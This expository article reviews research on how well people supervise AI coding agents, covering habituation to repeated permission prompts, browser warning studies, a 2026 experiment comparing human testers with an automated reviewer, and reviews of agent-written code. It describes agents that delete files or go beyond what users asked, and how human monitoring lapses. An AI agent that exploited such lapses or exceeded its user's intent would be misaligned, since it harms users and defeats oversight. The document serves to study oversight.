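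Even users with the right numbers may not be able to act on them. To skim 990 prompts and read ten, they would have to pay full attention as soon as one of the ten appeared. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over how they search for rare things, and that telling themselves the search is important isn't enough. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants not to answer "no target" automatically, but those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

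*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. In the only attempt that worked, the researchers inserted short bursts of pictures with many targets and told people whether each answer was right. People then found more of the rare targets but also gave more false alarms, which would be expected if they had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognizing one.

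Wolfe's claim may be slightly too pessimistic, because motivation seems to help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar benefit from people's own motivation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues also reduced the effect by planting known targets among the pictures, though mainly for targets like the planted ones (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026).

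Staying attentive also takes effort, which the 20 seconds don't measure. People who watch for rare events for long periods report tiredness, restlessness and headaches. Grier and colleagues (2003) consider this evidence that sustained attention is hard work and that lapses occur when it drains a limited capacity. If so, reading the eightieth prompt of the day takes more effort than reading the first, and a user who reads dozens of harmless prompts may have less attention left for a dangerous one.

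### Judging people against the best possible monitor

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should distinguish complacency from sensible skimming by comparing how often a person looks at a display with how often an ideal monitor would look. A person with several displays can divide their attention perfectly and still miss a failure on one of them while looking at another. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their warning that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

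By this standard, the 33% detection rate in the 1993 experiment does not establish complacency on its own, because it measures how many failures people caught, not how often they looked. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out the ideal in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, and compared it with data from a similar flight simulation. People with constantly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the ideal, which is consistent with complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

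One model of gauge monitoring implied that people should check the gauges equally often however reliable the automation is. This conflicts with the simple calculation for permission prompts, in which a lower error rate always justifies less reading. How often people should check depends on which downsides each model counts, so two observers could watch the same person and disagree about whether that person was complacent.

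The owner of the sports shop faced the same difficulty. Checking the order history for two minutes might have revealed the problem. If the agent misreads one such request in 1,000 and the check has an 80% chance of exposing the mistake, checking is worthwhile only if the lost records would take more than about 42 hours to replace. If the agent misreads one in 100, which seems plausible for a word as vague as "inactive", the threshold falls to about four hours.

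## How repeated confirmation dialogs stop being read

A user can decide that a permission prompt isn't worth 20 seconds of reading. But someone who has seen the same dialog many times may also stop noticing what it says without deciding to ignore it, and then miss the one prompt they would have wanted to read.

### How habituation works

Vance and colleagues explain the effect with a theory that Groves and Thompson published in 1970. When a person first sees a dialog, the brain forms a model of it. It automatically compares each later dialog with this model, without the person noticing. If they match, the brain suppresses its usual response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking carefully. If they don't match, the person pays attention to the dialog as something new.

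The model is a kind of memory, so it fades. After a night without the dialog, the model matches it less well, and part of the response returns. But one night is usually too short for the model to fade completely, and each further day of dialogs should strengthen it.

Suppose the owner of the sports shop approves 20 prompts on Monday, all in the same white box with the same two buttons. The theory predicts that the owner will look at Tuesday's first prompt more carefully than Monday's last, but less carefully than Monday's first. By Friday, the owner may only glance at even the first prompt of the day.

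### Habit, tiredness and disbelief

Habituation is easy to confuse with habit. A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off because the action has worked before. After 200 approvals, a user may reach for the "Allow" button as soon as a box opens. Habituation affects whether the user notices what the box says. A user with a strong habit could read "Delete 1,200 customer records" and click before understanding it, while a habituated user might look straight at the words and not register them.

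Experiments don't always separate noticing a warning less from clicking through it out of habit. Vance and colleagues list a 2007 experiment in which Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón put a warning's buttons in random positions. People then ignored the warning less often in risky situations, which the researchers attributed to reduced habituation. But moving the buttons would also interrupt a habitual click, even if the text was no more noticeable than before.

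Tiredness is different from habituation. A tired user responds less to everything, including a dialog they have never seen, whereas a habituated user should still respond to something new. The common phrase "warning fatigue" doesn't distinguish between the two.

People also ignore warnings they have read, because previous ones were false alarms. This "crying wolf" effect comes from a judgement that the warnings are unreliable, so a new colour or layout would do little to change it.

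### Five days in a brain scanner

Most early studies of security warnings inferred habituation from what people did or said. In a 2012 study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. But habituation happens outside people's awareness, so they can't reliably report it.

Vance and colleagues tried to observe this directly. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 spent about half an hour in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, at the same time of day on five consecutive days. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 pictures for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. The pictures included 40 computer warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were polymorphic, meaning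 that their appearance changed. Each day they appeared once with a warning symbol, once on a red background, once with a jiggle and once with a zoom.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings recurred within a day. Activity in the insula, a region associated with expecting something bad, fell from day to day. People's eyes also paused less often, averaging 9.1 fixations per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The total time their gaze rested on the picture fell less, from 2.35 seconds to 2.08. But these people were lying in a scanner with nothing else to look at, and they had to rate every picture. A user with work waiting behind the dialog might look away much sooner.

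In the eye-tracking analysis, the average number of fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth viewings of the day. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of that drop. The brain scans also showed recovery from one day to the next, except on the fifth day.

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by 0.31 for the unchanging warnings and 0.20 for the changing ones. Across the week, the decline was only about a fifth slower for the changing warnings. Neither the scans nor the eye tracker showed the greater overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues had predicted for the changing warnings.

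Much of the drop in attention to repeated warnings seems to happen almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning, with further drops after that.

### Three weeks with an app store

Reduced attention doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. A person might recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still correctly refuse it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to see what people did.

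Researchers built an Android app store and told students it was not connected to the research team. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install three apps on their own phones and rank them. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

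The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 permission screens a day. About a third of the screens contained a forbidden permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one, but after three weeks they rejected 64%.

Some students always saw the same screen design, and their rejection rate fell from 87% to 55%. The others saw 16 designs, half of them animated, and the store switched to a new set of four every four days. Their rate fell from 87% to 76%.

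In the researchers' statistical model, each additional screen of the unchanging design lowered the odds of a rejection by less than 3%. Over the roughly 71 screens that a typical student saw, the odds fall from about eight to one to only slightly better than even. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejecting the next risky app, although this estimate is imprecise.

Each app had its own list of permissions, so the text changed from screen to screen even for the students who always saw the same design. The new text was not enough to keep people reading. Many agents' permission prompts are similar, showing a different action each time in a standard box. The students also knew exactly which four permissions to look for, an advantage that an agent's user lacks.

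Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty. They also had a small reason to accept, since rejecting an app meant finding another one. Vance and colleagues reply that neither group faced consequences, yet the group with changing screens did much better. This is good evidence that attention accounts for the difference between the groups, but disbelief could still have contributed to the decline in both. In a final questionnaire, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They evidently still thought the forbidden permissions were dangerous when asked about them.

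### Whether warnings hold attention better than other pictures

In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) tested whether people habituate less to warnings than to ordinary screens, as they might because a warning concerns a possible threat. They scanned 22 people, who saw 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each, and another 20 software screens once. The participants pressed a button to indicate whether each picture was common or uncommon in their experience.

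The response in most of the affected brain regions kept falling over all six viewings. Some regions, including the front of the insula, responded more strongly to warnings than to software screens, but their response to both faded at a similar rate. In the visual areas, the response to warnings fell more slowly, but the response to software screens had been stronger and so had further to fall. The participants knew that the warnings were mock-ups, and a warning about their own files might have held their attention longer.

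As the pictures recurred, activity increased in a brain network associated with mind wandering, yet participants kept pressing a button for more than 94% of the pictures. Similarly, a user who keeps answering prompts quickly may be taking in less and less of them.

To check whether tiredness explained the result, Kirwan and colleagues compared the last viewing of the repeated pictures with the screens that appeared only once. The new screens produced a stronger response in almost every region, so tiredness can't easily explain it. Tiredness may have contributed a little, because the last viewings came late in the session while the new screens were spread throughout.

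Researchers disagree about why neurons respond less to a repeated picture. One explanation is that neurons need time to recover after firing. Another is that the brain predicts what it will see next and responds less when the prediction is right. In some experiments, the size of the effect changed with how often people expected pictures to recur, which supports the second explanation. Both processes may play a part. If prediction matters, a prompt that appears exactly when the user expects it may be especially easy to overlook.

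### When the words in a familiar dialog change

Researchers can't easily show participants the same security warning dozens of times, because participants soon realise what the experiment is about. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore used a dialog unrelated to security. They paid online workers to spend five minutes dismissing it as many times as they could, and 872 finished the task.

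A status line in the dialog counted how many times the person had dismissed the dialog, and at first only the "yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early, and the "no" button started working. Only 14% of people with a plain dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared. In another group, which saw the change after only 22 repetitions, 13% did.

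The status line had never contained anything useful, so ignoring it was sensible until it changed. The result also doesn't distinguish habituation from habit. Some people may have read the instruction just as they clicked "yes", like the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment who realised a moment too late that they had pressed the wrong key.

Everyone in this experiment had seen the dialog many times, so it couldn't measure the effect of repetition. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with additional groups who had seen the dialog less often. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third after more repetition.

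Both experiments also tested designs meant to draw attention to the status line. In 2013, high-contrast yellow and black text barely helped, with 15% of people responding at once. The same colours had worked well in an earlier experiment, but there people saw a software installation dialog only once, and the suspicious detail was a publisher called "Miicr0s0ft". A design that works the first time people see a dialog may therefore no longer help by the twentieth.

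Designs that delayed the "yes" button or required some action first did much better, and 44% to 74% of people responded at once. The best of them made people retype the status line. These figures may be slightly too high, because people annoyed by the obstacle had more reason to try the "no" button. In the later experiment, the two designs that made people interact with the changed text worked just as well after more repetition, while some other designs became less effective.

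The obstacles take time even when nothing is wrong. One design required people to swipe the mouse across the text, which took a median of 37 seconds on the first attempt. With practice this fell to under five seconds, but the swipe still added three or four seconds to every dialog.

### When different dialogs look alike

People can also treat a dialog they have never seen as familiar. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied the wording and buttons of a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer users consented when the request was polite or when the button labels made clear that the choice was voluntary. This was surprising because social psychologists had found that polite requests make people more likely to agree.

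Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that software licence agreements have trained people to click "accept" without reading, because most programs can't be installed without agreeing. People then do the same with any dialog that looks like a licence. A politely worded request looks less like one, so more people stop to consider it. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page as signs of how carefully users were deciding, but they didn't observe the users' past experience with licences. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that some people who would rather not consent may refuse once a button makes it clear that they can.

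*The Fog of Warnings* reports a more direct test, an online experiment in which people became habituated to a frequent non-security notification and then saw a single security warning. They paid less attention to the warning, judging by their mouse movements, and were less likely to heed it. The researchers attributed this to habituation carrying over from the notification to the warning, not to tiredness.

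An agent's permission prompts are far more alike than a licence agreement and a privacy notice are. If habituation carries over from one dialog to another, a user who approves dozens of prompts to rename files may give less attention to the first prompt to delete a file.

### Browser warnings that people heed

The strongest evidence that people don't simply ignore warnings comes from web browsers. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt used data from Chrome and Firefox to find out what people did with more than 25 million real warnings. Some concerned malware, some concerned phishing, and others appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a website's identity from its security certificate. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked past:

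| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, users heeded most of the warnings. The data came only from people who had agreed to share it. Akhawe and Felt thought these people might worry less about risk than others do, in which case the average user would heed even more warnings.

Earlier laboratory experiments had recorded higher click-through rates, between 55% and 80%, for a similar Firefox certificate warning. In one of these experiments, 46% of participants explained that they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Participants who trust the researchers have a good reason to ignore a warning they would heed at home.

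Later studies also found that people heed many warnings. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) reports that Chrome users clicked past about a fifth of malware warnings, and that their choices depended partly on the site's reputation and their browsing history. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice stand out, which raised the share of people who heeded it by nearly 30 percentage points. But people can heed a warning without understanding it. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), which surveyed more than 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings, notes that many still didn't understand them.

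### Rarity, accuracy and effort

Rarity probably explains part of the difference. Over the five weeks of the Chrome data, installations that showed a given kind of warning showed it about 1.9 times on average for phishing, 2.8 for malware and 3.7 for certificate warnings. Users clicked past the more common kinds more often, as habituation would predict. But one extra warning a month seems too small a difference to triple the click-through rate, even if the extra exposure adds up over years.

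Chrome's certificate warnings show a similar pattern. Users clicked past 82% of the most common type, which concerned certificates from an untrusted issuer, but only 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as common. They also dismissed the common type faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Kirwan and colleagues cite this finding as evidence of warning fatigue. However, the two warnings differed mainly in a short explanation of the problem, so the gap also suggests that some users were still reading it.

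Whether users read a warning also depends on how accurate it is. One study that Akhawe and Felt cited found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered a false certificate warning because of a configuration mistake. A user who clicks past several of these without harm learns, correctly, that certificate warnings can be false. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt compared six rules for how long a browser should remember a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. They argue that repeating a warning the user considers false damages trust in the browser without making anyone safer. But if the browser never repeats the warning, a user who ignores it by mistake will not see it again.

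The browsers' different rules also distort the comparison between them, because Firefox could remember a user's decision permanently and Chrome could not. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warnings. Chrome would record nine clicks past ten warnings, or 90%. Firefox would show the second site's warning only once, so it would record one click past two warnings, or 50%, for the same behavior.

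Extra clicks seem to deter few people. Chrome required more clicks than Firefox to get past malware and phishing warnings, yet its users got past them more often. Chrome users also got past certificate warnings at twice the rate of Firefox users. Those warnings took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but the malware and phishing results suggest that the number of clicks may not explain the gap. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the final confirmation for a certificate warning went ahead. The designs that resisted habituation in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment also required extra effort, but unlike additional clicks, that effort made people interact with the words they needed to read.

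Browser warnings have another advantage over permission prompts. A browser shows a malware warning only when a site, or something on it, is on a list of suspected dangers, so the user learns something just from seeing the warning. The safe response is often easy too, since another site may have the same information. An agent may show a permission prompt before every command, harmless or disastrous, and refusing delays work the user asked for. The user can then tell a good action from a bad one only by reading the prompt's text, which people stop doing.

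## What users do with the permission prompts of AI agents

If people stop reading repeated dialogs, users of an agent that often asks for permission will probably sometimes approve actions they would have refused if they had read the prompt. In 2026, Anthropic tested how often this happens.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

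Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Luck in the choice of testers could have moved the human figure by about two points. The standard error of a proportion p among n people is

√[p × (1 − p) / n]

which here is √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 11.5% to 15.6%. Wilson's method, which is usually more accurate for small proportions, gives 11.6% to 15.8%. Neither interval allows for the possibility that paid testers behave differently from people doing their own work.

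Since a tester and auto mode both judged every command, it's possible to compare them case by case. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The 247 commands on which they agreed don't show which was better. If the two were equally good, the 806 disagreements should have split roughly evenly, but they split 800 to 6, which can't plausibly be luck.

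The table also suggests that these testers would have added little protection to auto mode. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder for people to spot as well. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Habituation would produce such a decline, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been more hurried from the start. Repetition within the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the early dangerous commands. Some may have brought the habit from their everyday work, and others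 may not have understood the command or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

### How far the result applies to real work

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a file. This could matter a lot, since people clicked past browser warnings much more often in laboratory experiments than at home. Developers protecting their own work might well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

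The study's task may have been easier than real supervision for other reasons too. The testers knew about the evaluation, which might have made them more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas the ski shop's prompt about 1,200 inactive customers looked reasonable.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result describes only the group as a whole. It could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully would help a company in the first case but not in the second.

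A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's announcement gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this study. In an earlier test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded in the same article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

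The company also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. It didn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, auto mode's 937 successes are a few correct judgements repeated many times, and the 89% is much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

The software developer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have made those attacks fail. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

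Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

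Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real stakes, but users chose their own mode. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves do their riskiest work under manual approval, which could raise the manual figure even if the review works well. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, and six sessions in each group are seriously harmful. The figures would be 6% and 2%, even though seriously harmful sessions were equally common in both modes. Anthropic also didn't report how often human graders agreed with the model. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the comparison of real sessions.

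### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate for permission prompts is weak evidence that users approve them without reading. Anthropic took the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts as a sign that many users do this, and it may be right. But if users should refuse one prompt in 1,000, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything without reading and so catches no mistakes.

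By this reasoning, a 97% approval rate is fairly low, and an attentive user could easily reach it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and users presumably wanted most of those too.

The rate was 93% in the earlier article on auto mode, so the share of refusals has fallen by more than half. The approval rate doesn't show whether this is because agents have improved, users have become less careful, or agents now ask about different things.

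Signal detection formulas give a rough estimate of how well people tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous prompts and 3% of ordinary ones, their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.8 and their criterion (c) is about 1.5. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, sensitivity was about 3.7. The two refusal rates come from different groups of people, and the true sensitivity is probably somewhat higher because some of the 3% were surely justified refusals. Still, the estimate suggests that many people, besides being reluctant to refuse, seem to take in little information that would help them recognize a dangerous prompt.

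Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan contains many choices that a user could reasonably want to change, and rejecting it may just be a convenient way to ask for a revision. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't establish that users catch more of the dangerous mistakes in plans than in permission prompts.

### Rules and settings that remove the prompt

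Many prompts never appear because users have told the agent not to ask. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer, to run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all users with one of these broad rules could be either 48% or about 24%.

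About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Someone may switch off the prompts on a spare computer that holds nothing valuable, so these choices don't necessarily reflect carelessness. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the goal of working faster.

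Switching off prompts sometimes contributes to serious damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports about 13 coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The way users reviewed actions, or failed to review them, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the agent had been free to act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the user's files, so even users who read it couldn't have judged the command. A few reports involved both problems. People post about lost files far more often than about sessions where nothing went wrong, so the counts don't measure how risky it is to switch off the prompts.

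### People who catch more

Yan (2026) found a very different catch rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average and allowed 94% of the actions the tasks required.

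Even that figure may understate how well the participants did. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call raises the share of blocked actions to 68%. Only seven people allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling.

Conditions were much better for catching out-of-bounds actions than in Anthropic's study. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to look for more. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and participants had no coding to do at the same time. Experiments on monitoring and on searching for rare things suggest that these conditions would raise the catch rate, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

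Another 35 participants first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Part of this gap may exist because participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those prompts. But the gap is also evidence that people who choose "ask" don't necessarily intend to refuse.

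*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published by scalex.dev, covers 409,000 decisions from a browser game about approving an agent's commands. Players caught about two thirds of the threats. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Some caught threats by refusing nearly everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. The article doesn't present the game as an academic study, and the game's time limit was artificial.

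### What developers say about their own reviewing

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Of 107 who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

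If the practitioners really do this, they are skimming sensibly, but the testers' behaviour makes it hard to believe that most people do. In the test, 86% approved a command that was dangerous and presumably unexpected. The practitioners may be more careful with their own files, or they may be describing what they intend to do.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code also approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind without close review. The share for a single kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some kind of action this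 way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code may not reveal a harmful action, because an agent could delete a folder of photographs and still write a flawless program.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. This result gives little support to the idea that warning people about incidents is enough, though awareness probably doesn't make people careless, and some unmeasured difference between the groups may explain the gap. Developers who inspect the agent's changes line by line reported reviewing four kinds of action more closely, including destructive commands.

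### Whether experience makes supervision worse or different

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.

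Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a falling share of manual approvals is weak evidence about how well people supervise.

The increase in interruptions is fairly small in absolute terms, and according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users don't intervene much more often. Claude Code sessions typically have about four turns, so at 9% per turn, an experienced user would interrupt about three sessions in ten, compared with two in ten for a new user.

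Some of the increase in interruptions may not reflect extra vigilance. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt, so the same objection may count as a refusal for the first user and an interruption for the second. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

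Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervene when the agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Those who gave agents more freedom reported approving more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

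Outside researchers have found lower interruption rates. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But after about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished. They objected about ten times as often after a turn as during it. Objecting afterwards works well for code, which a developer can change before using it, but not for an email that the agent has already sent.

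The two datasets also differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt. The agent may therefore seldom raise doubtful points, even if a user counts on it to do so.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more than familiarity with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which a model rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who had never written a program could rate as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to follow. Experts delegated more, setting off about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of those led by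 experts still ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those led by novices.

This suggests that people can delegate more without losing control if they know what the result should look like. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and users probably look more expert when the work is going well. The measure of success also depends on what the transcript shows, so if the owner of the sports shop had thanked the agent for deleting 1,200 inactive customers, the session could have counted as a success.

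## Reviewing an agent's work during and after the task

Users of coding agents object to the work far more often after a turn than during it, so catching mistakes depends heavily on how well they review what the agent has done. In experiments, most people check the work, but they often check things that would look the same whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

### Silent and visible errors in the same job

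Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to use a coding agent to produce short Python functions for jobs such as adding up members' bills or removing duplicates from a waiting list. Each participant did six tasks. The agent's first attempt was correct in two, contained a silent error in two and failed visibly in two.

Participants couldn't hand in a function until it passed a set of automatic checks. The visible errors failed these checks, and a comment explained what was wrong, but the silent errors passed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

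In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer could rerun the supplied example or test a cancelled charge without seeing the problem. But if they charged a member £40 and then refunded it, the balance would be £40 instead of zero.

The study had usable results for 71 tasks with silent errors. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the required test. In 40, they checked something relevant to what that function had to do, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the error. They recognised the error in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%).

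The other 43 tasks went wrong at different points:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but nothing specific to the task | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

To catch a silent error, a reviewer needs an idea of what could be wrong, evidence that would show it, and the skill to read that evidence. In about two thirds of the missed cases, participants never checked anything specific. When they had evidence that revealed the error in front of them, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases.

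Some participants may have had ideas they didn't bother to pursue. One said the tasks felt low stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing error in nine of 12 cases, but only one in 12 fixed a timetable error, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

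### Thinking of what could be wrong

People seem better at confirming that something is right than at working out how it could be wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that specifies what must be true of the function's output. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones.

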